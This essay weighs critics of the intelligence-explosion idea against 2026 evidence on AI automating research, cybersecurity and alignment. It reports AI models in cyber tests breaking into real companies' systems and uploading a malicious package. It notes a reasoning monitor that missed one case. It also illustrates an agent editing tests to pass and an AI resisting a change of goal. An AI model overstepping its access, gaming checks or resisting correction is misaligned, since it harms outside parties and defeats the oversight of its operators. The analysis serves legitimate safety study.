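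These results weaken two of Kelly's arguments. He asked what evidence there was that human intelligence is not already the maximum, and there is now plenty, at least in mathematics. He also said in 2017 that he could find no measure on which AI was improving exponentially. METR's time horizon has since doubled every few months, though it is based mainly on software tasks.

His point about thinkism still holds, because mathematics is the field where thinking achieves most by itself. A proof needs no laboratory, supply chain or customers, and a computer can check it. Success in mathematics is good evidence that AI can outthink experts, but weak evidence that it can make progress in fields where experts have to wait for results.

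Software lies in between. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. MIT Sloan's report on the study, *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), adds that downloads did not rise to match. Someone still had to decide what to build, check that it worked and find users. Some of the extra code may also have been worth little.

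That is what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, and it is a reason not to treat lines of code as a measure of progress. Still, a 30 per cent rise in releases is large by the standards of most industries. Also, the study covers ordinary software, whereas an AI laboratory that finds a better training method can use it without attracting customers.

### Sixty years without an explosion

The most sweeping empirical objection is that nobody has seen an intelligence explosion. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) titles a section "Sixty Years Without Empirical Validation", counting from Good's paper. He argues that no system has shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement, that people devised every major new design from 2023 to 2025, and that progress has followed smooth curves.

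The sixty years that have passed without Good's prediction coming true are weaker evidence against it than they seem. For nearly all of that time, no machine could design machines better than people can, so the prediction went untested. Similarly, nobody had seen a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1941, a year before the first one was achieved.

El Louadi's two charts do not supply the missing evidence. The first compares a smooth line of "observed" progress with the sharp jumps that an intelligence explosion would produce. But he calculated that line by putting the growth of computing power into a known formula, so it would have been smooth even if AI had started to improve itself. The second chart compares rising spending with shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but they had to shrink because the best systems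 were already scoring near 90 out of a possible 100 per cent.

His claim about autonomy has held up better. In August 2026 Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that leading figures in the industry believed machines had begun to accelerate their own development. The same month, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues fits both reports, since it shows a feedback loop, which El Louadi's account leaves out, but no explosion so far. Outsiders can't easily check whether people still devise all the major new designs, because companies don't publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. Cunningham and colleagues list that share among the most important missing data.

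Of El Louadi's claims, the description of AI systems as "narrow" has held up worst. It was already debatable in November 2025, and it is hard to apply to general-purpose models that settle famous problems in several branches of mathematics.

Even researchers who expect slower progress no longer treat an intelligence explosion as a remote possibility. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, who does not expect full automation until about 2040, gave about a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI systems more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, put the chance above 50 per cent. They agreed that either figure is high enough to require a plan.

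## From writing software to automating AI research

Carrico claimed that nobody writes better software by believing in a superintelligence, and that everyday programming does not support the forecast of one. The second claim fails if ordinary programming skill now helps improve AI systems.

A feedback loop alone does not refute the charge that these advocates fall back on ordinary engineering. Programmers have used software to write better software since the first compilers of the 1950s, which turned readable instructions into machine code, and no intelligence explosion followed. The strength of the charge depends on how much of AI research machines can do. That research ranges from typing code to deciding what is worth investigating, and AI has taken over far more of the typing.

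### Writing the code

The AI programming tools of the early 2020s mostly suggested how to finish a line of code. Their successors are agents, AI systems that open files, run programs and correct their own mistakes. Chan and colleagues report that the share of approved code written by AI at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Some research staff at the leading companies now leave all the coding to AI.

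The share of code written by AI is hard to interpret. If AI writes 80 per cent and the staff write as much as they always did, the company produces five times as much code as before. If the total hasn't changed, the staff have handed over most of their programming and are doing something else. Counting only approved code excludes the agents' discarded attempts, but it still measures code by length, so a thousand lines of routine checks can count for more than a new training method. Companies are also hard to compare because, as Tadepalli complains, each publishes different statistics.

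People still decide what the code is for and whether to accept it.

### Finding the bugs

Programmers spend much of their day working out why code that looks right doesn't work. SWE-bench, a standard test of this skill, gives an AI system a real problem from an open-source project and checks whether its repair passes automated tests. Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu and two colleagues found in March 2026 that the projects would still not accept many of the repairs that pass. Chan and colleagues cite this as a reason not to treat test scores as gains in productivity.

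Bugs in AI research can be especially hard to find because faulty training code often doesn't crash. Instead, the model learns a little worse than it should. OpenAI has a set of debugging problems from its own research. Its GPT-6 model fails some that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

OpenAI published more detailed results on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which measures where its agents help and where they remain unreliable. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on a training run. They failed 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a trained model.

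That weakness matters for an intelligence explosion because better inference software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Tadepalli's calculations suggest that the tighter limit on this feedback loop is how fast the cost of running AI falls.

### Running the experiments

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers often keep several agents working at once, and they now contribute code faster and run more experiments. The company hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

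OpenAI's agents are erratic at research. They can finish some tasks that would take a person days, but Udinmwen reports that they complete just 46 per cent of those that would take two to four hours without help.

Anthropic measures the amount of supervision instead. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development (R&D) with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. The forecaster Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the share can't keep growing at the same rate, because even a fourfold increase would take it past 100 per cent, and AI probably took over the easiest work first.

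Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports a widely repeated figure, that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. This is less impressive than it sounds. The Rundown AI explains that OpenAI adds up the hours its agents run and divides by eight, which gives 3.1 agent-workdays. An agent that runs all night and fails therefore counts as more than a day's work. The figure can also understate the agents' work, because they are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete.

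The amount OpenAI lets its staff spend on AI is better evidence that the agents are useful. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000 worth. By November some were reaching $23,000. The August figures are based on customer prices, and OpenAI's own costs may be much lower, but the company could have used the chips for something else.

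### Choosing what to study

OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. AI systems are not helpless at this kind of judgement. Chan and colleagues cite work in which they predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed, and other work in which they were better at picking the next step. An automated system has also thought up its own ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. (Workshops usually accept papers more readily than the conferences that host them.)

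METR set a harder test by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The way companies train AI systems may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning depends on finding out whether an attempt worked. A computer can test a program in seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether a new research direction works, and even then people may disagree. Companies might partly solve this problem by training systems on old research whose results they already know, but that would teach a system to recognise good ideas, which is easier than coming up with them.

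### Twenty-seven hours or twelve minutes

The best-known measure of progress along this whole range of work is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group calculates it:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts every task six times.
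3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed, and reads off the task length at which that chance falls to one half.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them. It also averages over very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

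On METR's original plot, the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

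Long horizons are the hardest to measure. As of a January 2026 update, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had timed people on only five of them. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Measurements at every length are also biased upward, because the people METR timed had never seen the projects before. Someone who worked on them every day would have finished sooner, so a ten-hour horizon corresponds to less than ten hours of an experienced employee's time.

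Inside the companies, the horizons look far shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work, and requires success 80 per cent of the time instead of 50. He compares them with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, made by converting their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about twelve minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine. The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets the best models available against whatever the two companies were using. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, which are still very large.

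The twelve-minute figure is hard to reconcile with agents finishing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, unless task length explains only a small part of their failures. In OpenAI's figures, the success rate falls from 80 per cent to just under half when tasks are ten to twenty times longer. The other failures may come from vague instructions or missing background knowledge. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. These findings count against Tadepalli's estimate of how fast AI is taking over research tasks, which assumes that long tasks are the hard ones.

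Naam also answers the objection that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. The objection has some merit, because a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80 per cent horizon. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 89 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall.

An agent that succeeds half the time can still save a researcher a lot of time if its results are quick to check. Suppose a task takes the researcher four hours, and the researcher redoes the agent's failures. If checking takes half an hour, the researcher spends an average of two and a half hours per task. If checking takes two hours, the average is four hours and the agent has saved nothing. Many programs come with automated tests, but judging an unfamiliar research result can take nearly as long as producing it.

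### More code and faster research

OpenAI cautions that its overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its counts of code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. Thomas Kwa of METR explained the reasoning in a LessWrong post about Anthropic's figures, noting that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. If half of the work on every project is coding, even instant coding can at most double the number of projects researchers finish. A company that reports a much larger rise in code must be writing code that contributes less, or using code to replace some of the other work.

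A reader of the post described how this happened at their company. Cheap coding let the company test more product ideas, but it found good ones about as often as before. Demirer and his colleagues found a similar pattern among ordinary programmers, whose coding activity rose far more than their software releases.

METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and found that the company's survey of its own staff provided little evidence of how much faster they work. The sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and earlier research by METR had shown that people's answers to such surveys tend to be badly calibrated. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research might speed up a great deal before AI could do all of it.

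Anthropic then let METR interview its staff and examine its internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute. METR published the results in November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. If so, AI had raised the pace by at least half on the central estimate, and by at least 15 per cent at the bottom of the range.

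This finding is hard to attribute to wishful thinking. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of no more than 1.3 times for the year. Not everyone building these systems wants them to improve faster, either. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls AI an "alien mind" and hopes for a slowdown.

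The finding is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Mowshowitz, who believes the result, admits that anyone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and was otherwise steady. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

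The acceleration may also be narrower than it appears from a single number. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. That may be enough for a feedback loop in AI research, which mostly requires those two skills, but it is weaker evidence that AI is getting better at everything else.

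### Carrico's gap

A doubled pace falls far short of self-sustaining acceleration, since AI companies were still adding researchers and chips in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the gains from better AI were growing but too small for progress to sustain itself, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are approaching that point. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis, so outsiders cannot check the finding that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

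Even so, Carrico can no longer treat everyday programming and superintelligence as unrelated projects. An agent that repairs a training program at Anthropic is doing ordinary engineering that also helps produce a better agent. Nobody yet knows how far this process will go, but it supplies part of the connection that was missing from Anissimov's case in 2009. It also fits Carrico's view that any machine intelligence would grow out of everyday technical work.

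His other claim, that believing in a superintelligence helps nobody to write software, has not been refuted. Coding agents sell very well, so a company with no opinion about the singularity would have had good reason to build them. A believer could reply that OpenAI announced its research intern a year in advance and then built it, and that people who expect AI to automate research will probably work harder on agents that can do it. Testing whether the belief made any difference would require comparing companies that hold it with equally rich companies that don't, and hardly any companies without it remain at the front of the field.

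## From network security to keeping control of an AI

The continuity reply also depends on the premise that keeping intruders out of a network is a small-scale case of keeping control of an AI that already works inside it.

Carrico saw no such connection. In the October 2007 exchange, which appears with *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?*, he called malware and automated weapons "actual problems" and said that talk of superintelligence clarified neither. He told Anissimov that someone serious about dangerous machines would instead campaign for strict international conventions on automated weapons, multinational projects to police the spread of malware, and an end to secret military budgets. These are sensible ways to restrain people who misuse software, but they apply only when somebody is misusing it.

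### An infected blog

A few years later, malware infected the server that hosted Anissimov's own blog. Futurisms, a blog run by The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, gleefully asked whether the technical term was "an infestation of unfriendly un-AI". Anissimov replied that he didn't "know jack about viruses", and later deleted the post.

The next Futurisms post was more serious. Its writer argued that if anyone ever built a malicious AI, computer viruses would be its ancestor, or at least its forerunner, and that someone who wanted to be known for making AI friendly should therefore have mastered computer security.

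This complaint is nearly the opposite of Carrico's. He accused singularitarians of attaching themselves to security problems unrelated to their fantasy, while The New Atlantis accused Anissimov of neglecting closely related ones. Strictly speaking, both could be right, because Carrico denied that ideas about superintelligence help anyone fight malware, and the blog claimed that knowing about malware helps people think about AI. But Anissimov can hardly be guilty both of borrowing from an unrelated field and of failing to study a related one. If viruses are the forerunner of hostile AI, the continuity reply is at least partly correct.

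The Futurisms writer, who had studied software verification, also thought it laughable to promise that highly complex software would behave in any particular way, let alone a friendly one. Engineers can make such promises about some programs. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. But seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof needed an exact specification, which nobody has for friendliness.

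The writer then asked how people who can't keep malware off a blog could expect to control far more powerful technology. That is a good question, but it supports the warning about AI. A commenter likewise said that the infection illustrated Anissimov's worries and was not ironic. The Futurisms writers disagreed about whether the singularity would happen but agreed that bringing it about would be a bad idea. MIRI now campaigns to halt AI development, which puts it closer to their position than to Anissimov's at the time.

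In another exchange, with the usual roles reversed, Anissimov suggested that critics of transhumanism had religious motives. The New Atlantis answered that exposing the beliefs behind an argument does not refute it.

### Intentions and behaviour

The blog essay *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security* explains what malware and hostile AI might have in common. Its author created OpenZeppelin, a library of code for financial contracts that run on a blockchain. The essay defines a security vulnerability as a mismatch between what programmers intend and what their program does. Four of its examples show how broad this definition is.

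| Program | What its makers intended | What happened | Who found the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, an investment fund run by code (2016) | Investors could withdraw their own share | Someone withdrew far more, about $50 million | An attacker |
| Parity, a shared digital wallet (2017) | Only the software itself could use a certain function | An outsider destroyed part of the code, freezing over $150 million | A user, supposedly by accident |
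| A student program for five-in-a-row (1997) | It would learn to play well | It made moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed | The program |
| OpenAI's hide-and-seek players (2019) | They would learn tactics | They won by exploiting glitches in the simulated physics | The programs |

People found the first two gaps, and the programs found the other two only because they were ways to win. A misaligned goal has the same structure, since the system pursues something other than what its makers want.

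The definition is too broad, though. It would make a misspelt menu a vulnerability, whereas security specialists usually reserve the word for flaws that let someone do what the owner has forbidden. It also leaves out a difference in how flaws are fixed. A programmer can often find the faulty line in ordinary software and correct it, but nobody wrote the billions of numbers inside a trained AI system, so its makers have to correct a bad goal by training the system further and then checking whether that worked.

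Malware also has an author, who has a goal and writes the steps to reach it. It can still get out of control, as the Morris worm did in 1988 when it copied itself far more often than its author had planned and overwhelmed thousands of computers. But within days, programmers had analyzed the worm's code and knew what it would do next. An AI agent receives a goal and works out the steps as it goes, so an investigator can learn very little about its next move from reading its code.

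Carrico's remedies are less effective here because treaties and prosecutions work by deterring people who intend harm. If an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, a court can still punish whoever ran it carelessly, but the police may have no hostile plan to uncover.

### Whether good security would be enough

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, argue that a world safe against AGI, by which they mean AI that surpasses people, would already be safe against cyberattack. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

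1. Even if the first builders of an AGI lock it up securely, others will learn to build one, and some will release theirs.
2. An AGI on the loose will often be able to find the vulnerabilities in the systems it meets and invent attacks on them.
3. Only other systems that enforce rules can then restrain it, and they are no more reliable than the computers they run on.
4. So a world that is safe against AGI must have computers that withstand attack, including the kinds of attack that people already carry out.

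The first step in the argument matters most. If every AGI behaved well, the world could be safe from AI even while human criminals kept breaking into badly protected networks. The argument therefore holds only if people cannot count on AGIs to behave well, which is a reasonable assumption when many different groups are building them.

Peterson and her co-authors also point out that most techniques for building secure computers date from the 1960s and 1970s. In capability-based security, for example, a program can use only the files and devices for which someone has given it a kind of key. But the industry has built trillions of dollars' worth of software on weaker foundations and would have to replace much of it to use these techniques. Peterson and her co-authors call it "unrealistic wishful thinking" to expect that a massive attack would persuade governments and companies to replace it.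 They think a panic is more likely to send money into familiar methods that don't work. They would rather copy earthquake codes, which let owners strengthen old buildings gradually, during other renovations.

Even if the rebuilding were finished and nobody could break into anything, the world would still not be safe against advanced AI. An AI system may not need to break in, just as a bookkeeper who embezzles money doesn't need to pick a lock. Companies give agents access to their code, accounts and email because it makes the agents more useful. Stricter permissions would limit the damage, but they would also make the agents less useful.

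An AI system could also talk a person into helping it, as Vinge expected a superhuman prisoner to do. Peterson and colleagues list users among the vulnerable parts of a computer system, so in principle a complete defence would include them. But nobody knows how to fix people's weaknesses the way programmers fix software. Ordinary security work is therefore probably necessary for controlling an advanced AI, but it isn't sufficient.

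### Tests that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that they had entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic then searched the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. The company found a fourth in August. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

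All four of Anthropic's cases happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the case that came to light in August, the model attacked outsiders after it tried and failed to abandon the task.

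Anthropic first said that these were mainly operational failures, and that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation as too confident. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the record after editing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to admit that it might do harm, but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies shown the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system.

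The company concluded that its models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. This behaviour is closer to following orders without checking the target carefully than to plotting against their makers.

These experiments bear on Carrico's claim that the singularitarians' ideas clarify nothing about security. Malware does not give reasons for what it does, so a malware analyst would not have needed to test whether a system's stated reasons are its real ones. That question comes from research on alignment, a field that singularitarians helped to start. Carrico could reply that the researchers were studying a fault in an existing system, as he had recommended, and did not need to imagine a superintelligence.

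One of the four cases shows how hard it is to predict an agent. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When the researchers reran it from earlier points in the run, it continued the attack most of the time, so stopping may have been chance.

Critics can fairly say that ordinary precautions would have been enough. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar describes the OpenAI case as more about containment than about an attacker. He argues that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Anthropic agrees that its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. The models also lacked the public versions' safeguards and had been instructed to attack something.

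This diagnosis fits OpenAI's case less well, because its models escaped from an environment that was meant to contain them. Isolation also works only for systems that can do their job while isolated. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its test agents internet access, and in late July it found that they had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm. The legal news service Out-Law adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online, and that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt by the developers. That suspicion is hard to sustain for AISI, which sells no models and had to declare a security incident itself.

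Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught its three main incidents. The systems that block dangerous actions as they happen did well. A newer kind, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. Monitors that rely on an agent's own account can fail in a way that most defences against human intruders do not, which is some evidence that controlling an AI is a partly new problem.

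In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer Claude models still took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models always said they were in a simulation before acting. This time they were right, so the 30 per cent figure may be a poor guide to how they would treat a real target.

### Familiar weaknesses and new ones

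Outside the laboratories, most of the evidence from autumn 2026 favoured Carrico. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agents worked faster and more cheaply than human attackers and didn't need rest, but they were easy to detect. The agency said that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

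The people behind these attacks also had the usual goals. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals. Carrico had this kind of problem in mind in 2007.

The agency's statement described what attackers had done by November, but AI can do more than that. On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network and its hardest test so far. The network had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, unlike an easier one that a model first took over in April. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The newest model typically needed about 15 hours and $168. The same day, the NCSC published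 *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), telling organisations that AI's progress changes their calculation of risk.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the network was small and unusual and had no human defenders, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models' safeguards were also off. But the models still had to work out techniques that nobody had prepared for them, which is more than the NCSC had seen from criminals a week earlier.

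AI has also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that a model working with one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

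The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the bits cuts the work by far more than half. A million computers that each make a billion guesses a second would need about ten million billion years to try every possibility at 128 bits, but only about five hours at 64. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so the attack put no one's data at risk.

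On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. According to The Record, the British agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

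These findings limit the NCSC's November reassurance. Good security practice protects a company against careless mistakes, but it helps much less when the mathematics of an encryption algorithm is flawed, because the software may do exactly what its programmers wrote and still fail to keep data secret. The remedy is to replace the algorithm everywhere, which usually takes years. Peterson and colleagues' worry about weak foundations applies here too, since any system meant to restrain an AI would rely on cryptography to check who is giving the orders.

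The cryptographic results are evidence of skill but not of disobedience, because researchers wanted the models to look for weaknesses and the companies reported what they found. In the test incidents, the models did harm that nobody had asked for, but this is weak evidence of skill because in most cases someone had left a connection open. The warning about losing control would have stronger support if an AI system in ordinary use got past good defences to do something its owners had not wanted. None of the incidents disclosed by early December 2026 clearly fits that description.

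## From usable software to an AI that does what people mean

Carrico took his complaint about bad software from Jaron Lanier, who argued that belief in thinking machines makes programs worse for their users. Advocates of the continuity reply connect usable software more closely to superintelligence, because they see getting a program to do what its user means as a small case of alignment that remains difficult as programs become more capable.

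### Software that guesses

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) called his main objection to AI pragmatic. He argued that people who expect computers to become intelligent put up with obvious flaws in the software they already have, for the sake of a future that may never come. His example was Microsoft Word and PowerPoint, which guessed what people had meant to type. Almost everyone he asked hated these features, and he never met a Microsoft engineer who could turn them off completely on Lanier's computer. In a later book, extracted by the bookseller Powell's, he connects such features with a belief that the difference between people and computers is dissolving. He gives the example of a word processor, designed by friends of his at Microsoft, that was supposed to know when someone wanted to start an outline.

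In Turing's test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Lanier also argued that if the judge fails, the machine may have become more intelligent or the judge may have become less so. He thought that people lower themselves in this way every day, and that "we make ourselves stupid" so that software will seem smart. Americans, for example, borrowed money they didn't need because the programs that calculate credit ratings give higher ratings to people who borrow.

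His evidence that belief in AI caused the bad features is weak, since a company with no opinion about AI might also want to save people typing. Guessing is also sometimes useful. If a correct guess saves two seconds and a wrong one takes ten seconds to undo, the feature is worth having when it guesses correctly more than five times in six. But if an agent saves its user ten minutes when it guesses correctly and destroys ten hours of work when it doesn't, it has to be right more than 98 per cent of the time. The more a program can do, the better it has to understand what its user wants, or the more often it has to ask.

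Lanier's complaint therefore gives the continuity reply some support. The word processor annoyed people because it got their intentions wrong, and that kind of error does more harm when the program can do more than start an outline.

### Friendly and user-friendly

Seven months after Lanier's essay appeared, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposed a way to build machines that would be good for humanity. Yudkowsky used "Friendly", with a capital letter, for AI systems that can plan in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them.

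A program is user-friendly if it is easy to use. Software for forging photographs can be user-friendly. A Friendly AI would have to consider the people in the photograph as well as the user, and might refuse to forge it. Yudkowsky realised that customers would not always welcome this. He remarked that no company wants its data-mining system to argue with the chief executive that layoffs might be unFriendly.

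Friendly AI and user-friendly software both have to act on what a person means as well as on the literal command. Yudkowsky wrote that perfect software would have an interface "both telepathic and precognitive", and that even an imperfect Friendly AI should be sensitive to its programmers' intentions. He discussed a sceptic's story in which an AI is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis. It turns the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process, which the command did not forbid. Yudkowsky replied that the story is frightening only because everyone who hears it knows that the AI's action is wrong. If an AI fully understood how people make that judgement, it could avoid the mistake.

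Yudkowsky also gave a more everyday example, in which a programmer means to tell the AI that it has been Friendly but types "Fierndly". He wanted the AI to infer the intention behind the keystrokes. He added that it might guess the right word at once but still wait for the programmer to confirm it before acting. That behavior would have addressed much of Lanier's complaint about Word.

Alignment researchers also have to consider that an AI might resist changes to its goal, a problem that designers of word processors never faced. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the Singularity Institute's theory, imagines an AI in a car factory whose ultimate goal is to paint cars green. When the factory switches to red, the AI resists the change, because an AI with a new goal would paint fewer cars green. Word's features were hard to turn off because of how Microsoft had built them,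 not because the program was trying to keep them on.

The article's remedy is to have the AI treat its goals as guesses about what people want, so that it takes a correction as useful information. The article estimated that this would take little effort compared with creating the AI. That estimate was far too hopeful, given the institute's later verdict on its own alignment research.

### An agent that edits the tests

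Today's language models are much better than Word was at working out what people mean. A coding agent, for example, can explain what automated tests are for. But an agent may understand an intention and still act against it because its training rewarded something else.

Suppose an online shop's program miscalculates some delivery charges, so two of its ten tests fail. A programmer asks an agent to make all ten tests pass, meaning that it should correct the charges. The agent can fix the calculation, or it can change the expected answers in the two failing tests to match the program's wrong ones. All ten tests pass either way, but in the second case the shop still charges some customers the wrong amount.

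If a company trains the agent on many such tasks and rewards it whenever every test passes, a rare trick can become a habit:

1. At first, the agent edits the tests in 5 attempts out of 100 and tries an honest repair in the other 95.
2. Honest repairs succeed 30 per cent of the time and earn about 28 rewards. Editing the tests always works and earns 5.
3. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common. If the agent now uses each method in proportion to the rewards it earned, it edits the tests in about 15 attempts out of 100.
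4. Three more rounds raise that number to 37, then 66, then 87.

Real training is more complicated, and the agent would get better at honest repairs with practice, which would slow the process. But the agent can learn to cheat without anyone giving it a wish to do so. If the company locks the test files, the agent may write a program that recognises the ten test orders and returns the expected charges. Secret tests are a better defence, but they cover only the mistakes somebody thought of.

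The cleaning robot that switches off its camera in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has the same fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related fault in the summer's test incidents, a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

### Learning from ratings

Nobody can write down everything that a person means by a request, but people can often recognise a good answer when they see one. Companies use this ability to train language models:

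1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. After many such choices, engineers train a second model, called a preference model, to give each answer a score that predicts what people will pick.
3. They then train the original model to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

In the usual version, the scores predict people's choices by this formula:

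chance that people prefer answer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is A's score minus the other answer's score, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of one point raises it to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points to 88 per cent.

This method supplies much of the missing intention. Raters can prefer a polite and relevant answer without defining politeness or relevance. A rater who opens the shop's test files and finds altered answers will mark the agent down, even if nobody thought to forbid altering them.

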